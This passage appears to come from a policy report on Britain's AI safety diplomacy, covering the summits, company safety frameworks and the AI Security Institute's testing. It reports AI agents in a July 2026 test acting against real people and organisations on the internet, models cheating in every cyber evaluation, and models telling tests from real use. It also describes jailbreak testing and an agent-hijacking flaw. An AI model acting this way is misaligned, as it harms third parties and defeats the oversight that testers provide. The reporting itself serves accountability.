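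The work is still done in roughly this way. Governments and international organisations nominate panel members, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. On the climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio's method is faster and makes it harder for a government to weaken a finding. It also leaves governments free to ignore the result, because none has endorsed the wording. The report describes evidence and avoids recommending policies.

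Britain pays for much of the work of organising the International AI Safety Report, and the AISI provides the secretariat. An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, along with a panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work. It also warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test proves less than it did. That warning bears directly on Britain's plans for testing.

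AI changes too quickly for an annual report to keep up, so Bengio's team added two shorter updates in late 2025. Some of the 2026 edition's judgements, notably on loss of control, looked dated before the end of the year. Even so, the report has given each new host a common body of evidence, whatever else that host wanted to discuss, and Britain could not have achieved this with a declaration.

### Seoul and the company commitments

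Britain kept some influence over the agenda by co-hosting the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024, which took place mostly online. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) describes an agenda of safety, innovation and inclusivity, so safety was already only one of three themes. The ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing session at Bletchley also issued the leaders' statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government (2024) reported that China sent a delegation and took part in the second day's discussions, and that countries had recognised the danger of models able "to evade human oversight".

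The main result was a set of promises by 16 companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each company agreed to do four things:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable
- explain in a published framework how it would keep risks below those thresholds
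- refrain from developing or releasing a model if it could not do so

The UK government announced that the companies had to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more firms joined later.

In the first check, made at the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. By December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research organisation METR, showed 12 published frameworks from 20 signatories. Six companies had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had produced a framework,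 but neither had Mistral in France or Inflection in the United States.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies qualified their commitments with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers acknowledge that aviation is a harsh standard for a field this young. But a company that matched the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the harsh standard does not fully explain the low scores. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework.

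Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. It published a six-page version three weeks later and a longer report in June. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5, but it did not say whether they had done so before the release.

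In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that a company that stopped alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were dismayed at first but came to see the change more favourably, because the company kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports, and the old promise had contained an escape clause anyway. They would rather a developer admit its limits than maintain a promise it will not honour. That is reasonable advice for Anthropic, but the change is bad for the Seoul commitments, because refusing to build or release an unsafe model was the only one of the four promises that could have cost a company much money.

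The commitments still had some effect. Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, before Bletchley, and the summits helped spread the practice from a few firms to a dozen. The commitments also gave those 60 parliamentarians a text to hold Google to. The frameworks have since gained legal force in some places, though not in Britain. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories to submit theirs to regulators, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

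### How later hosts changed the subject

Each host controls the agenda only until the next one takes over. CSIS predicted in 2023 that South Korea and France would be as free as Britain had been to set agendas that suited their national goals. The titles of their summits reflect the agendas they chose.

| Date | Place | Title | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from frontier AI |
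| May 2024 | Seoul and online | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Investment, adoption, public benefit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Development and wide access |
| June 2027 | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | Prosperity, and trustworthy and safe use |

France had an AI company to promote and investors to attract, and safety became one topic among many at the Paris summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. India then widened the agenda again to include what poorer countries could gain from the technology.

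In *What AI Summits Are For*, written before the Delhi summit, Leicht calls Bletchley slightly premature, Paris a contest in "naive boosterism" and Delhi at risk of trying to cover everything. He thinks the time for summit diplomacy on AI safety has passed, because the United States and China will decide how to govern the technology and will resist outside attempts to do it for them. He would use the meetings to help other countries plan for AI and strike deals over it. His argument fits what happened in Paris, but it fits less well with Britain's experience in 2023, when the Americans came, took part in the testing session and set up their own institute. Washington's attitude changed with its government and could change again.

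Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, alongside the UN telecommunications agency's annual AI for Good conference, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Its two priorities are safe and responsible use and prosperity for all, and the Swiss government says it wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, in charge and budgeted nearly 6 million francs. That is far less than it costs to build a leading model. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

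### Hollow, exclusive or upstaged

A week after the summit, British ministers told Parliament that it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Critics disputed this on three grounds.

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* found the event hollow. It called the declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" that added nothing to existing texts, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, had adopted in 2021. This is a fair description of the declaration's commitments. But both the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, a text about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The UNESCO recommendation had not achieved this, and the United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. Martin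 defends the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argues that the alternative was no meeting at all, since Britain had not competed with anyone for the right to hold it. He also thinks the event was really a conference, and that calling it a "summit" led people to expect a binding agreement.

More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners objected to the guest list in an open letter, arguing that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). In the version published by UNI Global Union, they complained of a "closed-door event" about remote dangers, with rules shaped by the corporations that build the systems. Britain could point to the preparatory events it had supported at the Royal Society, the British Academy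 and elsewhere, but attending those was a poor substitute for attending the summit.

In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) generally admired the event but found the complaint about exclusion hard to dispute. They also thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had influenced the focus on distant risks, which drew attention away from the harms their products already caused. But they defended the focus itself, because no other forum seemed about to take up long-term risks and they saw no sign that Bletchley had held back work on other risks. Martin, though a supporter, worried about this focus. He recalled that governments had once spent years preparing for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that did most of the damage.

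The third criticism was that the United States overshadowed Britain. Biden's executive order required some developers to report on their training runs and test results, which Britain had no power to demand from American firms. On 1 November, during the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris used a speech at the American embassy in London to announce a US safety institute and call for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, a pointed contrast with Sunak's narrower agenda. Martin suggests that the superpower had hurried to meet a date set by a smaller power, and that a more confident country would have taken this as a compliment. Cuéllar also credits the summit with spurring others to act sooner.

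Neither Martin nor Cuéllar is a disinterested witness. Martin was a guest, and Cuéllar's staff at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had helped Britain prepare. The order's timing is consistent with their account, but the US government decided its contents, and the White House had been dealing with the same companies since before the summer. Britain may have influenced the timing, but there is little evidence that it influenced what the Americans did, apart from the new institute, which Harris said would work with its British counterpart.

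### Opportunity and creativity

Britain did very well on opportunity, the first of Evans's four conditions. When Sunak announced the summit, ChatGPT had been public for barely six months, and dozens of experts had just compared the dangers of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The leading developers wanted governments to take an interest, and both the Biden administration and China were willing to attend. Britain had not created these circumstances, but it noticed them and held the summit within five months. If it had waited until 2025, it would have been inviting an American government that did not want to discuss safety. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, an agreement on human control of AI that he hopes to reach through the G20 in 2027, depends on the American government having become willing to discuss safety by then.

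Britain's record on creativity is more mixed. Australia's plan for Cambodia gave the parties a way round the point on which they were stuck. Britain faced two such obstacles. The United States and China distrusted each other, and governments could not see inside the models that companies were building. To get round the distrust, Britain split the summit, with a broad text for everyone on one day and a practical one for allies on the next. This won China's signature without losing the allies' support, but it postponed the question of how anyone would test Chinese models. To see inside the models, Britain offered companies a state institute whose technical staff could examine them without the companies having to submit to a regulator.

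These arrangements were clever, though some parts were borrowed. The scientific panel came from climate diplomacy, and Anthropic had begun the safety frameworks. But Britain never produced anything like Australia's Red Book, with a detailed answer to the most important question, who could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The chair's summary raised that question but deferred it to later summits, and the Seoul summit left the decision to the companies.

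## Testing: how a state institute gives Britain influence

Britain gave up control of the summit agenda when other countries took over as hosts, but it kept the AISI, the testing institute it had launched at Bletchley. The case for the institute is that good technical evidence is scarce. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they have commercial reasons to describe them favourably. A government that can examine a model for itself can warn its own banks and hospitals. It can also bring findings of its own to negotiations, which most other countries cannot do.

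Developers can also gain from state testing, because a state tester can draw on what security agencies know about cyberattacks and weapons, and may find a dangerous flaw before criminals do. Other governments may find it cheaper to work with an existing institute than to build one. All of this depends on the institute's competence and on developers giving it access to their models.

### From taskforce to institute

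Sunak's government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in spring 2023, gave it £100 million and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. That November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair.

The institute first had to hire people whom AI companies also wanted. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 new researchers and begun testing models before their release, according to AISI's progress reports. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies it needed to work with. It had also released Inspect, its software for testing language models, for anyone to use. A free tool can spread British methods to testers with no formal tie to Britain.

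Foreign governments were quick to sign agreements. France's research institute Inria did so in February 2024, the United States in April and Canada by May. Australia followed in May 2026 and Germany in June. The American agreement was the most practical, because it covered joint testing, shared access to models and staff exchanges. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

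### Money and staff

According to Mint's column *AI oversight*, the AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. Starmer's government allotted it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports. Burnham's government promised an additional £120 million in its October 2026 Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

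The American counterpart, originally the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI). It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute receives, according to the Associated Press (2026). In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa calls the AISI the only well-resourced institute among those founded by governments.

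The AISI is tiny next to a frontier developer, which can easily spend more on developing a single model than the institute spends in a year. Google and four other American companies plan capital spending for 2026 that averages over 1,500 times the AISI's budget each, although much of it pays for things other than training models. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in free use of their models, about three times what the AISI spends in a year.

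The AISI does not have to match these sums, because examining a model costs much less than making one. It needs skilled people most, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the institute's findings can reach the top of government quickly. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Hiring from the companies it tests helps the AISI understand their models, but it also means that some testers are judging the work of former colleagues.

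An institute's budget is a poor guide to how early it gets access to new models. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from the AISI until US authorities had tested them. Britain had to wait, although it had spent eight times as much on the AISI as the US had on CAISI.

### How the AISI examines a model

The institute mainly tests large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It combines quick tests, which can cover many models, with slower ones that come closer to real use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes both.

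For biology and chemistry, the testers wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience also answered them, scoring only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In a longer exercise, a model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure, and other AI models mark them out of ten. A mark below five means at least one essential part is missing. The AISI had some of the procedures tried in a real laboratory to check that instructions with good marks could work.

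The cyber tests begin with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately weakened system and find a hidden piece of data. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attacker must complete many steps in the right order. The testers normally repeat each task ten times for each model and compare the results with the time a human expert would need.

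Other studies measure what a model adds to a person's abilities. The AISI asked people without scientific training to write a procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those using frontier models than for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result is more worrying than a model's high score on a quiz, because it concerns people whose lack of expertise would otherwise have stopped them. But the study tested only written plans, and carrying one out also takes materials and practical skill.

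Finally, specialists attack the safeguards that developers use to make a model refuse dangerous requests. They record how much effort it takes to find a "jailbreak", a way of getting the model to answer anyway.

### What the tests have found

The official count of models the institute had tested was still "over 30" when Narayan gave it to Parliament in April 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the institute has since published results on several newer models. Its first public overview showed fast progress in every area it measured.

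| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% completed, early 2024 | 50% completed, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed, late 2023 | Over 40% completed, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success, 2023 | 60% success, 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |

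The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. In 2025 the testers first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task, which would normally need a person with over ten years of experience. Safeguards had also improved, though the AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

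Several of these figures were soon out of date. In spring 2026 the institute reported that the doubling time for cyber tasks had shortened. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models on multi-step attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks. In July the institute found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This measurement is useful to any government deciding whether it could manage without American models, and few governments could have made it themselves.

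The institute has also published evidence against its own methods. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In other work it showed that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. Publishing such awkward findings makes the institute's other results easier to trust.

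### Access depends on consent

The AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, as Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, put it in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). No British law requires a company to hand over a model, so the institute depends on developers' continued cooperation.

From the start, the AISI had trouble getting models to test before release. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that it had been unable to get some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused. Access then improved. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release.

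On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the AISI. It was the first Anthropic release the institute had not tested beforehand, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials reportedly saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

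On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from the AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to an American official, the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. On this account Britain could still test a model, but only after the US, and if the company is in a hurry, Britain may have no time left to do so before the release.

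In October Narayan announced that the AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The announcement was therefore vaguer than NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story that treated it as an American reversal and a win for Burnham. Narayan said that anyone relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

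The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied to restore access, and he credited a summit that King Charles III had held with technology executives. Britain had built the AISI to gain diplomatic influence, but that autumn it was using its diplomatic influence to keep the AISI supplied with models.

### What the AISI makes public

After two years of mostly private reporting, the AISI pooled results from many models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and avoided comparing individual models or developers. It left out the details of dangerous tasks, because a precise account of how a model helped someone make a weapon would help others make one. In 2026 the institute began to publish much more about individual models, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3.

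The government still keeps some details of the AISI's testing private. When asked what the government knew about the institute's assessment of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, Narayan (2026) replied in *Grok* that ministers give no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests or can access. Outsiders therefore cannot always tell whether the AISI tested a model and found nothing serious, found something and did not disclose it, or never had access to the model.

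A tester that needs a company's consent has a reason to be lenient with it. The AISI's record in 2026 suggests that it has at least sometimes resisted this pressure. On 28 September, when OpenAI was one of the companies it most needed, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders cannot know how many findings the institute chose not to publish.

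On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a July request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs were away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that public institutions should not treat Parliament like this. The complaint may reflect a busy summer more than secrecy, but the institute has to answer to the people who fund it as well as keep the trust of companies.

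### The July 2026 disclosure

In December 2025 the government said that no model in the AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But on 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AI agents (models that carry out many steps by themselves) had gone beyond their assigned exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

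AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, although nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a human reviewer rejected malicious code, and investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

The AISI had made the episode possible. To measure the models' full abilities, its staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which was common practice among testers. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so agents treated them as impossible to complete within the rules, and it had no monitoring designed to stop a test in progress.

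The AISI published an account of all this within about a week. It told the people and organisations affected, promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. It reported on its security changes on 1 October and on the causes of the models' behaviour on 23 October.

Some of the reaction was scathing. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote, "It happened again," and described the AISI as having accidentally attacked other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently reported incidents of their own, but the AISI is supposed to be checking them.

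The damage to the institute's standing seems to have been small. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra within weeks. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it a month after the disclosure, but also from everyone else outside the United States, which suggests a different cause. In October the government gave the institute more money, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the decision alongside the safety incidents of the preceding months. The Budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026).

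Disclosing the lapse probably helped. Several outsiders already knew about the agents' activity, so the story might well have come out anyway, and a leak would have looked much worse. The disclosure also gave other testers a detailed warning about a practice many of them shared. Being open does not excuse the lapse, and a second similar one would be much harder to explain.

### The Network

Britain also tries to influence how other governments test AI. In November 2024 a group of government testing bodies founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although India has founded its own institute.

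The members have run joint testing exercises, in which several institutes try out the same methods and compare results. The third, in July 2025, examined AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Britain helped to lead the second and third exercises, but the United States took part in neither, according to Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham. Those two exercises therefore took place without the country whose companies make most of the models.

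Washington continued to work with Britain, however. In July 2026 the AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The United States evidently had less enthusiasm for a ten-member group with "safety" in its name than for British testing of a Chinese competitor.

Rachovitsa writes that the United States and Britain proposed changing that name in 2025 but that other members rejected the idea. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". By December the resistance had ended, and at a meeting in San Diego the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities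 and the pace of AI development. The new name commits members to very little, which may have made it easier for the Americans to remain.

At the same meeting, Britain became the Network's coordinator. The coordinator organises the discussion and leads the drafting, much as a summit host does on a larger scale. By February 2026, members had agreed that a test needs a clear purpose, repeatable methods and an honest statement of its uncertainty, and that testers should consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much to publish or how to test a complete AI product rather than the model inside it, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

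The Network finished its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for independent testers and covers choosing a test's aim and a suitable benchmark, making results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance, and keeping proper records. Other members took on some of the unsettled questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems, Canada's about what testers should disclose, and France's about what to prioritise when money and time are short.

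This work is useful and could outlast any one government's enthusiasm, since testers everywhere need results they can compare. But the document supplements existing American guidance. Agreeing on how to measure a danger also does not settle how much of it is acceptable, or what a government should do about a model that exceeds the limit.

### Evidence that findings change decisions

Testing brings influence only if it changes what someone does, and the best evidence that it does concerns AI companies' safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that working with the US and British institutes led to "real-world security improvements", and the work included joint attempts to break OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also says that the AISI has worked with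 companies to fix problems. Both OpenAI and the government have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because a company has little reason to leave a weakness in place once someone has shown it how to fix it.

OpenAI's most detailed example, though, comes from CAISI, the American institute. Its experts found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with a way to hijack the agent, the flaws could let an attacker take control of the computer and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI did this with a small fraction of the British institute's budget, so a few very good specialists may matter more than an institute's size.

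The AISI's findings have also influenced British policy. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, ministers wrote to warn business leaders about AI-assisted attacks. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cites the AISI's tests of the model. Without the institute, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of its own product or wait for someone else's results. Burnham also draws on the institute's assessment in arguing for his Manchester Compact.

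There is much less evidence of influence abroad, and no well-documented case of another state changing its policy because of an AISI finding. Foreign governments have signed partnerships, founded institutes and helped write guidance, which shows that they respect the British model, but this is a weaker kind of influence than changing their policy. The trade association techUK, which had lobbied for the institute's extra money, calls the AISI "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence" in *Budget Bytes* (2026) but gives no example of a foreign decision that the AISI changed.

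There is also no well-documented case of the AISI stopping or delaying a release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in 2026 that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Ministers would not say whether the AISI had tested Grok, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the danger, gave a warning that xAI ignored, or never had the chance to test the model. In all three scenarios, the decision to release belonged to xAI. After the July incident, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out making it compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

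The record is thin partly because the AISI can report a flaw privately and the developer can fix it before launch, without the public learning of either. Some successes must have gone unseen this way, but the same secrecy would also hide failures, so the government cannot ask others to take the successes on trust. It could publish, some months after each release, how many serious flaws the institute had reported and how many the developer had fixed.

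### Capacity

Britain does better than any other government on money and staff, which Evans counts as part of capacity. It has also concentrated these resources in a part of the field where a hundred or so good specialists can make a difference.

Britain has also sustained this work so far, with the AISI testing models continuously since late 2023 and publishing more each year. Keeping this up will become harder because better models need longer tests, more computing power and closer supervision. The July incident happened because the AISI's precautions had fallen behind the models it was testing. The budget looked generous in 2025 but may soon be only adequate, which is a good argument for the additional £120 million.

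The comparison with Australia's work on Cambodia shows that British capacity is weakest in access to models. Australia supplied everything it needed itself, from the officials to the working papers. The AISI has its own experts, methods and software, but it depends on others for the models it tests. More money cannot fix this, since even with double the budget the institute could still be without access to a new model on the day of its release.

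## Niches that other countries have built

Most other middle powers have chosen to draft rules, write testing software, run forums or speak for poorer countries. Unlike the AISI's testing, these services do not depend on access to developers' models. They cost less than a testing institute, but rivals can copy them more easily.

Many governments have tried to build a niche in AI governance. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes a paradox in which forums on AI multiply while only a few states participate continuously in the most important ones. Companies and campaigners attend many of these forums, but governments still settle the agenda and the wording. A country that drafts the text therefore has some influence, at least over what the text says.

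### Rule-drafting: Japan

Japan held the 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process that May, and by 30 October they had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, including identifying risks, watching for flaws after release, reporting publicly on models and securing them against attack.

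CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by an American advocacy group, traces how the code later acquired a reporting system. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, and the OECD opened it to everyone in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's 11 actions. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not verify them or certify that reporting companies comply with the code.

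By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years, so the code reaches companies over which Japan has little legal power. No Chinese company has filed. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations, including Mistral AI, had pledged by May 2026 to use a new version of the questionnaire, but Mistral's report had not appeared six months later.

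The new version is simpler, and the OECD designed it partly to attract small and medium-sized firms. It launched in Paris during France's G7 presidency. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, more than any other country's. The country holding the presidency may therefore be good at recruiting its own firms. No British organisation appears in either year, although Google, which owns DeepMind, reported from the United States in 2025.

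The rising total is only mildly encouraging, because those who have filed include organisations unlikely to build a dangerous model, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. The reports from frontier developers are more valuable because readers can compare what a company says from one year to the next, although they still have to rely on the company's own account.

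Japan has also sought support outside the G7. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group for countries that back the process. The group had 58 member countries and regions in October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and 66 by March 2026. Only 34 of them came to that month's meeting in Tokyo, and nine sent a minister, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced there is also voluntary, and its first item is a series of workshops on the OECD's principles and questionnaire.

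CAIDP supports the process and belongs to its community of partner organisations. But in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal protection they need, and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law. Japan could hardly have secured enforceable law through the G7, whose members include both the EU's largest economies and the United States. Japan did get every member to accept one text, and the Italian, Canadian and French presidencies have each built on it.

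### Tools and research: Singapore

Singapore has concentrated on practical help for companies. It published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has updated it since. In 2022 it released AI Verify, software that companies can use to test their own systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness and to record how they manage risks. The government made the code free to use in 2023 and set up a foundation to maintain it.

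Also in 2023, Singaporean and American officials published a mapping between AI Verify and the main US framework for managing AI risks. A company that had followed one could see how much of the other it had already covered. The mapping saves companies money, and neither government had to change its rules.

Singapore also gets researchers from rival countries to agree on what research is needed. In April 2025 it brought together about 100 of them, including academics from Chinese universities and staff of leading American AI developers. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of systems already in use. This research agenda includes little about how governments should regulate AI, which would have been much harder to agree on. It does not commit anyone to carrying out or funding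 the research.

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that Singapore's position adds to its influence. Because much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its undersea cables and data centres, its certificates and audit rules come to carry authority in neighbouring countries. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence is that industry consortia have used the framework as a template. Tran cites no foreign regulator that accepted a Singaporean certificate in place of its own checks.

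In 2026 Singapore mostly contributed to other countries' projects. One of its officials led a discussion at Japan's meeting in Tokyo, and its institute wrote for the Network about testing complete AI systems. This brings less publicity than hosting a summit, but it costs little and is unlikely to offend anyone.

### Partnership-building: Canada and France

Canada and France proposed an international AI partnership in 2018, well before ChatGPT made AI governance urgent. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States, India, Japan, Britain and the EU. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported experts from universities, companies and campaign groups, who worked on topics including responsible AI and the future of work. Members did not have to adopt the experts' recommendations.

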